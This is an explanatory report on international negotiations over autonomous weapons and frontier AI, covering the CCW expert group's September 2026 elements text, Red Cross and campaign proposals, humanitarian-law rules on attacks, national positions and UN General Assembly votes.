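# Treaties on military AI and international coordination on frontier AI safety: what has been proposed and what has been agreed

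## What do the terms mean, and what forms can an international agreement take?

Governments are negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and other military systems, and over the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots. The talks on weapons centre on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties, has discussed weapons that attack without a person approving each strike. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of possible provisions, the "elements text". A review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November gave the experts two more years, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported, and left open whether the result will be binding.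 Talks on general-purpose models take place mostly through summits, contacts between governments and promises by companies.

### Weapons, software and models

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, describes how these weapons work in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and its software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the signature of one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object the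 weapon will hit or when.

Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that warships use against incoming missiles, can already work this way, usually supervised by an operator who can cancel the attack. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary examples. A drone whose remote pilot picks the target and fires falls outside the definition. States still disagree about the exact wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, starts from a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components".

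A decision-support system is military software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by when each is used in the targeting process. An autonomous weapon acts only during the attack, while decision-support software can also help planners draw up the target list beforehand and assess the damage afterwards.

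The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir and used by US forces in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The software proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which cites the Washington Post and the Guardian. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) credits Maven with the strikes in its headline, but the article makes clear that people still made the decisions to fire.

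A thousand targets a day is about one every minute and a half. Many teams work in parallel, so the figure can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on a given target, but it does explain a worry that the ICRC raised in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. People under pressure tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and an officer who attacks on that output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp".

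The same system can also be of either kind, depending on its setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target on its own.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, which is the model inside Maven. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can calculate training compute before training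 starts, which makes it a convenient threshold for rules, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

### One attack under the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards those rules as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the protocol.

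Suppose a commander wants to disable the enemy's air defences around a town. She launches loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until their sensors detect a preset type of target and then dive on it. She has set them to look for one model of military radar, inside a fixed area, for one hour.

Under the principle of distinction, she may direct the attack only at combatants and military objectives. A military radar is a military objective by its nature, and it will almost certainly still be one in an hour. But if she sets the munitions to look for utility trucks because enemy soldiers have taken some over, trucks carrying families out of the town would fit the same profile. The ICRC considers targeting people even more difficult, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection within seconds, and a sensor may not detect the change.

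Proportionality forbids the attack if the civilian harm she should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. The test depends on what she could foresee at the time. Harm includes indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power because the blast cuts a cable. Because the strikes form one concerted operation, the military advantage may include what each radar's loss contributes to breaking the whole air-defence system. But she does not know which radars the munitions will find. One may stand in a field and another beside a block of flats, and the attack must be proportionate in either case.

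A commander must take precautions both before and during an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires her to do everything feasible to verify the targets, to choose the means that will harm civilians least, to warn the population where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the facts change. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. If a weapon whose operator can abort the attack would do the same job, she may have to use that weapon instead.

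Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins, and this question is less settled than the rules that apply to attacks. The ICRC's view is that the attack begins when the weapon is activated. On that reading, the commander must judge every possible strike in advance, which she can do only if the area, duration and number of strikes are small.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires each state party, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the munitions in the example would need to understand what besides the radar could set them off. If a software update later changed how the munitions select targets, the state would have to review them again. The ICRC says the duty also covers decision-support systems that affect how forces use their weapons. Each state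 conducts its own reviews, and Article 36 does not create an outside inspector or require states to publish the results.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is an agreement between states that creates legal obligations, and a protocol is usually a treaty attached to an earlier one. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states meant to create obligations, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists declarations and memoranda of understanding beside treaties and conventions, and the Collection's introductory note, as reproduced by ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization, describes all of these as names for binding instruments. But many other documents with the same titles are not binding.

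Negotiators first adopt a text. Adoption establishes the text's form and content, according to DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. Governments then sign it. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains that where a treaty requires ratification, signature does not yet bind the state to the treaty but does oblige it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. A state can sign a treaty and leave it unratified indefinitely. The United States signed Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 and has never ratified it.

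A treaty enters into force when it takes legal effect, normally once a set number of states have ratified it. The CCW opened for signature on 10 April 1981 and entered into force on 2 December 1983. Each of its protocols binds only the states that accept it and takes effect six months after the twentieth state does so, which means a protocol on autonomous weapons would not bind any state on the day it was adopted.

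A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state. For example, it might accept a protocol on autonomous weapons but exclude the guns that defend its ships. According to the UN glossary reposted in WUNRN's *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS* (2013), reservations must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty can restrict or prohibit them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines allows no reservations.

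A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible for the breach and must stop it and repair the damage. These duties can be hard to enforce, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach. This does not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so an army still may not attack civilians if its enemy violates the treaty. Courts can also try individuals for grave violations of IHL as war crimes.

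### The weaker forms

Most of what governments have agreed about AI is not in treaties. The table lists the forms an agreement can take, roughly from most to least binding.

| Form | Whom it binds | How it takes effect | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or protocol | States that have consented | Entry into force after enough ratifications | Legal responsibility; possible countermeasures or court proceedings |
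| UN General Assembly resolution | No state, as a rule; it can direct the UN's own staff | Adoption by the Assembly | Criticism in later debates and votes |
| Political declaration | Endorsing states, politically only | Publication and endorsement | Diplomatic criticism |
| Summit statement | Governments that endorse it, politically only | Release at the meeting | Usually awkward questions at the next summit |
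| Bilateral understanding | Two governments, legally only if they so intend | Exchange of texts or joint announcement | The other side may stop cooperating |
| Company commitment | The company that makes it | Publication by the company | Lost reputation; legal action only where a contract or statute applies |

A General Assembly resolution can still lead to further work. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he summarised in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). Repeated resolutions with wide support can also serve as evidence of what states regard as customary law. Political declarations have no comparable institution to carry out follow-up work. The United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023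 and issued a revised text that November. States join by endorsing it. The "blueprint for action" of September 2024 is a statement from one of the REAIM summits on military AI.

The ranking is less strict for the lower forms. Two governments can make a bilateral text fully binding if they choose, and an unwritten understanding that both find useful may outlast a declaration with fifty signatures. Governments can also set up an incident channel, an agreed line by which one warns another of a serious AI incident, without a treaty.

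Company commitments are the easiest to make and to withdraw, and governments can override them. Anthropic and the US military disagreed over who controls the use of the company's tools in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic in government systems, with a six-month phase-out. According to Washington Post reporting cited by The Decoder, if Anthropic's chief executive had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

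Negotiators can draft the content of an agreement before deciding its legal form. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces proposals in the expert group back to 2018, ranging from a binding treaty to a political declaration to no new measures. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the same paragraphs could end up in a protocol or in a declaration. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's position that the work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

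### Consensus and majority

Under a consensus rule, a text passes when no delegation formally objects, even if some dislike it. The CCW works this way, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. The General Assembly votes, with one vote per state, and needs a simple majority for most questions and two thirds for important ones. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour. A month later the CCW's review conference could not agree to start such negotiations. A News reported that the United States and Russia were among the opponents.

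Consensus affects the wording as well as the outcome. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the elements text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, thought these compromises made the text valuable, since every delegation had given something up for it.

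Supporters of a treaty can avoid the veto by negotiating in a forum that decides by majority vote, such as the General Assembly, but if the main military powers objected, they could decline to ratify the treaty and would not be bound by it. The 1997 mine ban came about because most states judged the CCW's restrictions too weak. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast fall in casualties but concedes that military powers' reluctance is still an obstacle to eliminating mines.

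### One technology, two sets of talks

Diplomats call technology "dual-use" when it has both civilian and military uses. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a model that picks out tanks in satellite images, and sometimes the same model serves both purposes. NDTV pointed out that the Claude inside the US military's Maven system is the one people use to write e-mails. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, named dual-use technology among three matters that need urgent attention from governments.

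Governments hold two sets of talks because they divide the subject by whether the user is military or civilian. Defence ministries and disarmament ambassadors handle weapons, in Geneva and in the First Committee, and the Secretary-General's report on military AI appeared under the agenda item "General and complete disarmament". Technology and economics ministries handle frontier models, along with the AI safety institutes that some of them have founded. Each group tries to stay out of the other's subject. According to Digital Watch, the GGE agreed in 2017 that its work should not hamper civilian research, and in 2019 that a possible use in weapons was not by itself a reason to restrict research. Agreements on civilian AI often carry a national security exclusion, a clause that exempts military or security uses.

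The division between military and civilian AI suits rules about use much better than limits on the technology itself. A ban on attacking people with autonomous weapons, for example, can leave civilian uses of the same software unrestricted. A cap on training compute would constrain both defence ministries and chatbot companies unless negotiators exempted the military, in which case they would need a way to tell military chips from civilian ones.

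## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibit and require?

The main proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armed forces use the rest. The Red Cross and the campaign Stop Killer Robots both favour this "two-tier" approach, and many governments have taken it up. Switzerland's delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that his government would judge the draft partly by whether it kept this approach, according to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

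### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, proposes two bans. The first would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot foresee and limit. A weapon that kept learning after launch would be one example, since it might come to attack things it never attacked in testing. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people directly.

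For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations of use and the scale, including the number of strikes. Tight limits make the outcome easier to foresee. Doubling the radius of a search area, for example, quadruples the ground a commander has to know about. The ICRC has suggested since 2021 that forces could limit the situations by using these weapons only where there are no civilians.

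Two of these points were missing from the expert group's draft of July 2026, so the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed treaty language for them. One new paragraph would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profiles otherwise represent people. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. They could not be used against a truck or bus that soldiers have only borrowed.

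The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. Sensors may fail to detect that someone is surrendering or wounded, and the law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread from armies to criminals, armed groups and police forces. Under human rights law, police may use force only when absolutely necessary.

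The proposed ban depends on what a weapon targets, so an autonomous weapon that targets tanks would fall under the second tier, even though a hit would probably kill the crew.

Stop Killer Robots proposes a slightly different first tier, which would ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The ICRC's other ban is based on a weapon's effects, while the campaign's is based on the user's control over it. The two bans would often cover the same weapons, but they could differ on a weapon that behaves as expected and that nobody can call back after launch.

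### The elements text, part by part

The elements text of 4 September 2026 is weaker than either proposal, and it is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair had circulated a revised draft, CRP.1/Rev.1, on 3 September.

The rolling draft of December 2025 had five parts, and the adopted text covers the same subjects. Delegations changed the wording considerably in the last week, so phrases quoted here from the December draft may not match the adopted text.

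The first part characterises the weapons. The draft by the GGE on LAWS required that a system "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The final version uses the similar words "is capable of". On the last evening, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record the group's understanding that a system belongs in the category because of what it can do, whatever its primary function or its designers' purpose. On that reading, the Patriot missile system seems to belong there because it has an "auto-fire" mode, even when an operator approves every shot.

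Fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch to a target a person has picked, were harder to classify, so the group excluded weapons directed at a "specific group of targets". According to the chair, this means a group that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to hit, it still counts as an autonomous weapon. In a session transcribed by the UN, one delegation thought that "specific" made the paragraph more precise but preferred a broad characterisation to a narrow one.

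The second part affirms that IHL applies. The December draft placed obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also repeated the old law-of-war principle that custom, humanity and public conscience protect people where no treaty does. Under the draft, IHL applied "regardless of the technology used", but the chair told delegates on 3 September that he had removed the reference to technology because some rules concern only specific weapons.

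The third part contains the prohibitions. The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate or that forces cannot use in compliance with IHL. It also prohibited attacks on civilians and any use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Almost all of this is already law. The ICRC valued the sentence about effects because it applies the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to these weapons, but it asked for more so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

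Another paragraph in the December draft went beyond use and would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL, except for the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair removed it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might have weakened duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked a reference to transfers. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also contains no references to design and development. These changes leave a text mainly about use. A government could build and store a weapon before anyone settled whether firing it was lawful, although the government would still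 have a duty to conduct legal reviews.

The same part of the December draft said how people should stay in charge. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and make sure they can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. These measures are close to the limits in the ICRC's second tier, but the draft presents them as things that states "should" do. The draft also advised states to restrict use to "military objects", but this measure was gone by July. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also has no reference to ethical considerations.

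The fourth part deals with risk. The December draft asked states to carry out legal reviews, repeat them after major modifications, test weapons in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. It also covered bias in data sets and automation bias, which is excessive trust in machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete the list's opening words, "in addition to their legal obligations", because the campaign wanted the measures to become legal obligations.

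Much of the disagreement was over four terms in the July draft, which required weapons to be predictable (users can foresee what they will do), reliable (they do it consistently), traceable (investigators can reconstruct what happened) and explainable (someone can say why). Some delegations objected that IHL has no agreed definitions of these terms. On 3 September the chair kept them and added explanations. Human Rights Watch found none of the four in the final version, so the group must have dropped them in the last day and a half. According to the chair's summary to the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later, the final version still requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". An earlier draft would have had states ensure that people actually understood them.

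The fifth part covers accountability. Under the December draft, states and individuals remained responsible for their decisions because they could not transfer responsibility to a machine. States were to provide understandable controls and clear instructions, suppress violations, and maintain internal procedures for investigating incidents. In September the chair reworded the closing paragraphs to allow for differences in national obligations, and he shortened one to its essential point so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Investigators may also find these duties harder to carry out without the traceability requirement.

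Much in the record therefore supports Austria's complaint about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes. Austria's delegate had called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis, and the Swiss delegate had warned that further deletions could upset the whole package, but more deletions followed. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that delegations had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but Human Rights Watch also judged the result a sufficient foundation for negotiating one.

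### Two phrases for human control

The group reached consensus, but on wording that governments can still interpret differently. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had listed human control and the definition of the weapons as key disagreements and thought the group might well end without consensus.

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013. They usually say this means that the person using the weapon needs enough information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to think, and a way to limit or stop the attack. A weapon that does not allow this would be unlawful, however accurate. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that there can be no meaningful accountability without such control. The argument is persuasive in criminal law, where prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused intended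 a crime or knew that it would follow. A commander who could not have foreseen a strike on a school bus may have a good defence, and so may the programmer.

The December draft used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary. On open sea with no civilians near, a ship's gun might have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk while its crew waited for approval. A drone over a town needs much closer supervision. The best reason for preferring this phrase is that it is hard to write one fixed standard that permits the gun and still protects the people in the town. The drawback is that each government assesses for itself what its context is.

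The draft also treated judgement and control as a means, "needed" to ensure that use complied with the law. A government that believes its weapon complies with very little supervision could conclude that very little is enough. It could not draw that conclusion if meaningful human control were a separate duty.

"Judgement" and "control" are also different requirements. An officer exercises judgement when she chooses the type of target, the area and the hour, all of which she can do before launch. Control suggests that she can still affect what happens afterwards. In automatic transcripts of the September meetings, both the chair and Türkiye say "control and human judgement". If the adopted paragraphs use that order, "human" applies only to judgement, and a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control.

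According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its interpretation before the group adopted the report. It said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Campaigners had noticed the move away from the word "meaningful", and UNODA's programme for that week included a side event with the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

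The scope of the text is also disputed. Human Rights Watch says the group narrowed it from all international law to IHL alone, which would leave out the human rights rules that govern police. The chair described the standard for human control as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Many lawyers think human rights law continues to apply in wartime, so his phrase could be somewhat broader than IHL alone. Neither version clearly covers police use of such weapons in peacetime.

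### Is new law necessary?

Russia opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing arguments for "preventive" restrictions. Russia considers human control important but thinks each state should choose its form. The delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm.

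There are serious arguments for this position. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, including weapons invented after states wrote the rules. A machine does not panic or seek revenge. An army can let a drone wait and look again where a frightened soldier would shoot, because the army risks losing only equipment. If an autonomous weapon did distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. The UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances", in the same resolution that reaffirmed the ban on weapons unable to comply with IHL.

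The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair answer to promises of cleaner war, but it doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of commanders' decisions about what to bomb and how often. A comparison of civilian harm from autonomous and human-directed strikes on similar targets under similar conditions would settle the matter, but neither side has offered one. Russia's argument about precision supports permitting a munition that attacks military radars, which the ICRC would permit anyway, but it is much weaker for a weapon that cannot tell whether a soldier is surrendering.

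Austria wants new law because it fears that national interpretations will multiply and undermine existing law. The ICRC adds that common rules would reduce legal risk for weapons developers and spare them costly redesigns. A specific ban is also easier to apply than a general principle, since a soldier can more easily tell whether a weapon is set to attack people than whether the expected harm will be "excessive". The ICRC's favourite precedent is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies used those weapons widely. The comparison is limited because autonomous weapons are already in use and are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers.

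Türkiye resisted rules that merely restate the law because it never joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. If it accepted the word "must" without comment, others might later cite the text as evidence that the protocol's duties are customary law and bind Türkiye too. Its delegation stated that the "must" paragraphs apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

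The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and it sought flexibility on human judgement in the September text, according to Reuters. Its own guideline is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot keep to its intended time and area must stop its attack or get input from an operator. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Exceptions include certain supervised systems for defending bases and ships.

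The best case for this approach is that a directive can be detailed and officials can revise it in months when the technology changes, while a treaty may stay the same for decades. American delegations have also long argued that manual control can make an attack less accurate, since a missile that corrects its own course may hit the intended target more often than one steered by a pilot. But the directive bans no category of autonomous weapon. It binds only the American military, whose leadership can rewrite it without the consent of Congress or any other government. The 2023 version also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

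China has proposed a ban on a very small class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features. They are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five. Such a ban would be easier for military powers to accept than the ICRC's, and negotiators could widen it later, but it would change very little because few armies want a weapon they cannot stop.

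China did not repeat that definition at the September preparatory meeting, where its delegate welcomed the experts' report and called for a mutually acceptable mandate. In November it was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian. That position is compatible with wanting a protocol that prohibits almost nothing.

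### One munition, two kinds of target

The loitering munition in the earlier example is set to hunt one model of military radar. If an engineer loaded a different target profile, the same munition would look for the heat and outline of a person on foot. The table classifies both settings.

| Text | Set to hunt a military radar | Set to hunt people |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | Lawful within limits on area, duration, situations and scale | Prohibited |
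| Stop Killer Robots proposal | Lawful with restrictions, if people can meaningfully control it | Prohibited |
| December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS | Lawful if the attack complies with IHL | No specific ban, but contrary to the advice to attack only "military objects" |
| Elements text, September 2026 | Lawful if the attack complies with IHL | No specific ban; depends on the attack |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Permitted after senior review | Permitted after senior review |
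| China's 2022 proposal | Outside the ban if a person can stop it | Outside the ban if a person can stop it |

With the radar setting, the munition fits the characterisation in the elements text because the commander has chosen a class of targets and the munition selects from it. If scouts had found a battery of three radars and she had sent the munition against those three, they would probably count as a "specific group of targets", and the munition would fall outside the text. The ICRC would accept the radar as a target, but a commander who followed its suggestion about civilians would keep the munition away from any radar beside a block of flats. A profile that matched every radar signal would also include airports and weather stations. The ICRC's rule would exclude these, and the principle of distinction already protects them.

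The texts differ on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the elements text, a government could defend an hour-long attack on a strip of land between two trench lines where no civilian had lived for months. Critics could answer that the munition cannot recognise a surrendering soldier, so its user cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. Both sides would be relying on the same sentence about anticipating and limiting effects. The ICRC's paragraph would prohibit the attack outright because the weapon's target profile represents a person.

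The two versions may look identical in a warehouse, so either rule could be hard to check from outside. The rules also differ in when the duty begins. The ICRC's ban would cover a state that develops the second profile, even if it never launches the munition. The elements text no longer refers to design and development, so it mostly concerns what happens once a commander decides to use the munition.

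## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons produced since 2013?

Thirteen years of talks in Geneva have produced eleven guiding principles, the elements text of September 2026 and, in November, an instruction to draft an "instrument" by 2028, but no binding rule. Much of the argument was over mandates, the short texts in which the parties to the CCW tell their experts what to work on. The parties decide by consensus, so each mandate shows how far the most reluctant governments would go at the time.

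### Informal meetings and guiding principles

In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged governments to halt work on lethal robots until they had agreed rules for them. The Stop Killer Robots campaign began the same year. That November the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene experts informally "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of autonomous weapons, as quoted by Digital Watch. The experts met for four or five days a year from 2014 to 2016, and reports of their discussions went to the parties' annual meetings.

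Informal meetings can't adopt anything on behalf of states, so the parties set up the GGE at their five-yearly review conference in December 2016 (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). Delegates to the GGE speak for their governments and can agree on conclusions, which the parties may later turn into law.

In 2019 the states agreed on eleven guiding principles. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* ("A Mechanical Answer"), one is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Another is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for dealing with the subject, which helps governments that want to keep the talks there. The principles are not binding and do not identify any weapon as unlawful.

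Countries struggled to agree even on general language. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organization that follows the talks, describes a round in which both countries objected to naming human control as a critical issue. Russia also resisted the suggestion that the negotiating group might go on to develop parts of a "normative and operational framework". Both countries have since accepted a text that refers to human control, so the talks have changed their positions, at least on wording.

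### The failure of 2021 and the mandate of 2023

By the sixth review conference, in December 2021, a majority of the parties wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping them. The conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). The US representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out (Fortune, 2021). Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for Stop Killer Robots, called the result "a complete failure".

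The next report, which the experts agreed in July 2022, supported the critics. According to Stop Killer Robots, it contained no prohibitions, regulations or commitment to negotiate. When the parties met to consider it, a few states used the short time available to propose amendments that the campaign considered largely irrelevant.

Pressure then came from outside the CCW. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. On 1 November the General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). About two weeks later the CCW's parties agreed a stronger mandate, under which the experts were to "formulate, by consensus, a set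 of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A speaker at a later briefing called this wording "a carefully crafted formula" (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The First Committee's vote may have helped produce the new mandate, since it gave reluctant governments a new reason to show that the CCW could still achieve something.

The group was to meet for ten days a year, or thirty days over three years, and report to the review conference at the end of 2026, just as Guterres's deadline for a finished treaty expired. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) called the mandate the "lowest common denominator".

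The annual meetings of the parties did little to speed up the talks. Reaching Critical Will reported that in November 2025 the delegates skipped their general debate, set the dates for 2026 and finished in 31 minutes. The experts did more under in den Bosch. According to the reporter Olivia Le Poidevin, most delegations at the experts' last session supported the draft, but the United States and Russia then had it weakened. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia Did Not Withdraw Its Objections") says the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The group adopted the amended text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

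### The votes in New York

Governments have also voted on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly every year since 2023. A resolution goes first to the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. The committee voted on the 2026 resolution on 29 October, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

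| Date | Body | Votes in favour | Votes against and abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| December 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 against, 11 abstaining |
| December 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | A small minority |
| October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 against, 9 abstaining |

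The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The UN's own *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) confirms the 2024 result, and Stop Killer Robots reported the 2025 vote. Much of the drop between the two 2023 votes is due to attendance, since ten fewer states took part in the second.

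Support stayed at around 160 states while the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on the dangers. He received 58 submissions from governments, some of them joint, and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. In 2024 the Assembly arranged informal consultations in New York for 2025. It did not order negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch. The resolution of October 2026 calls for negotiations, and 92 per cent of the states that voted or abstained were in favour.

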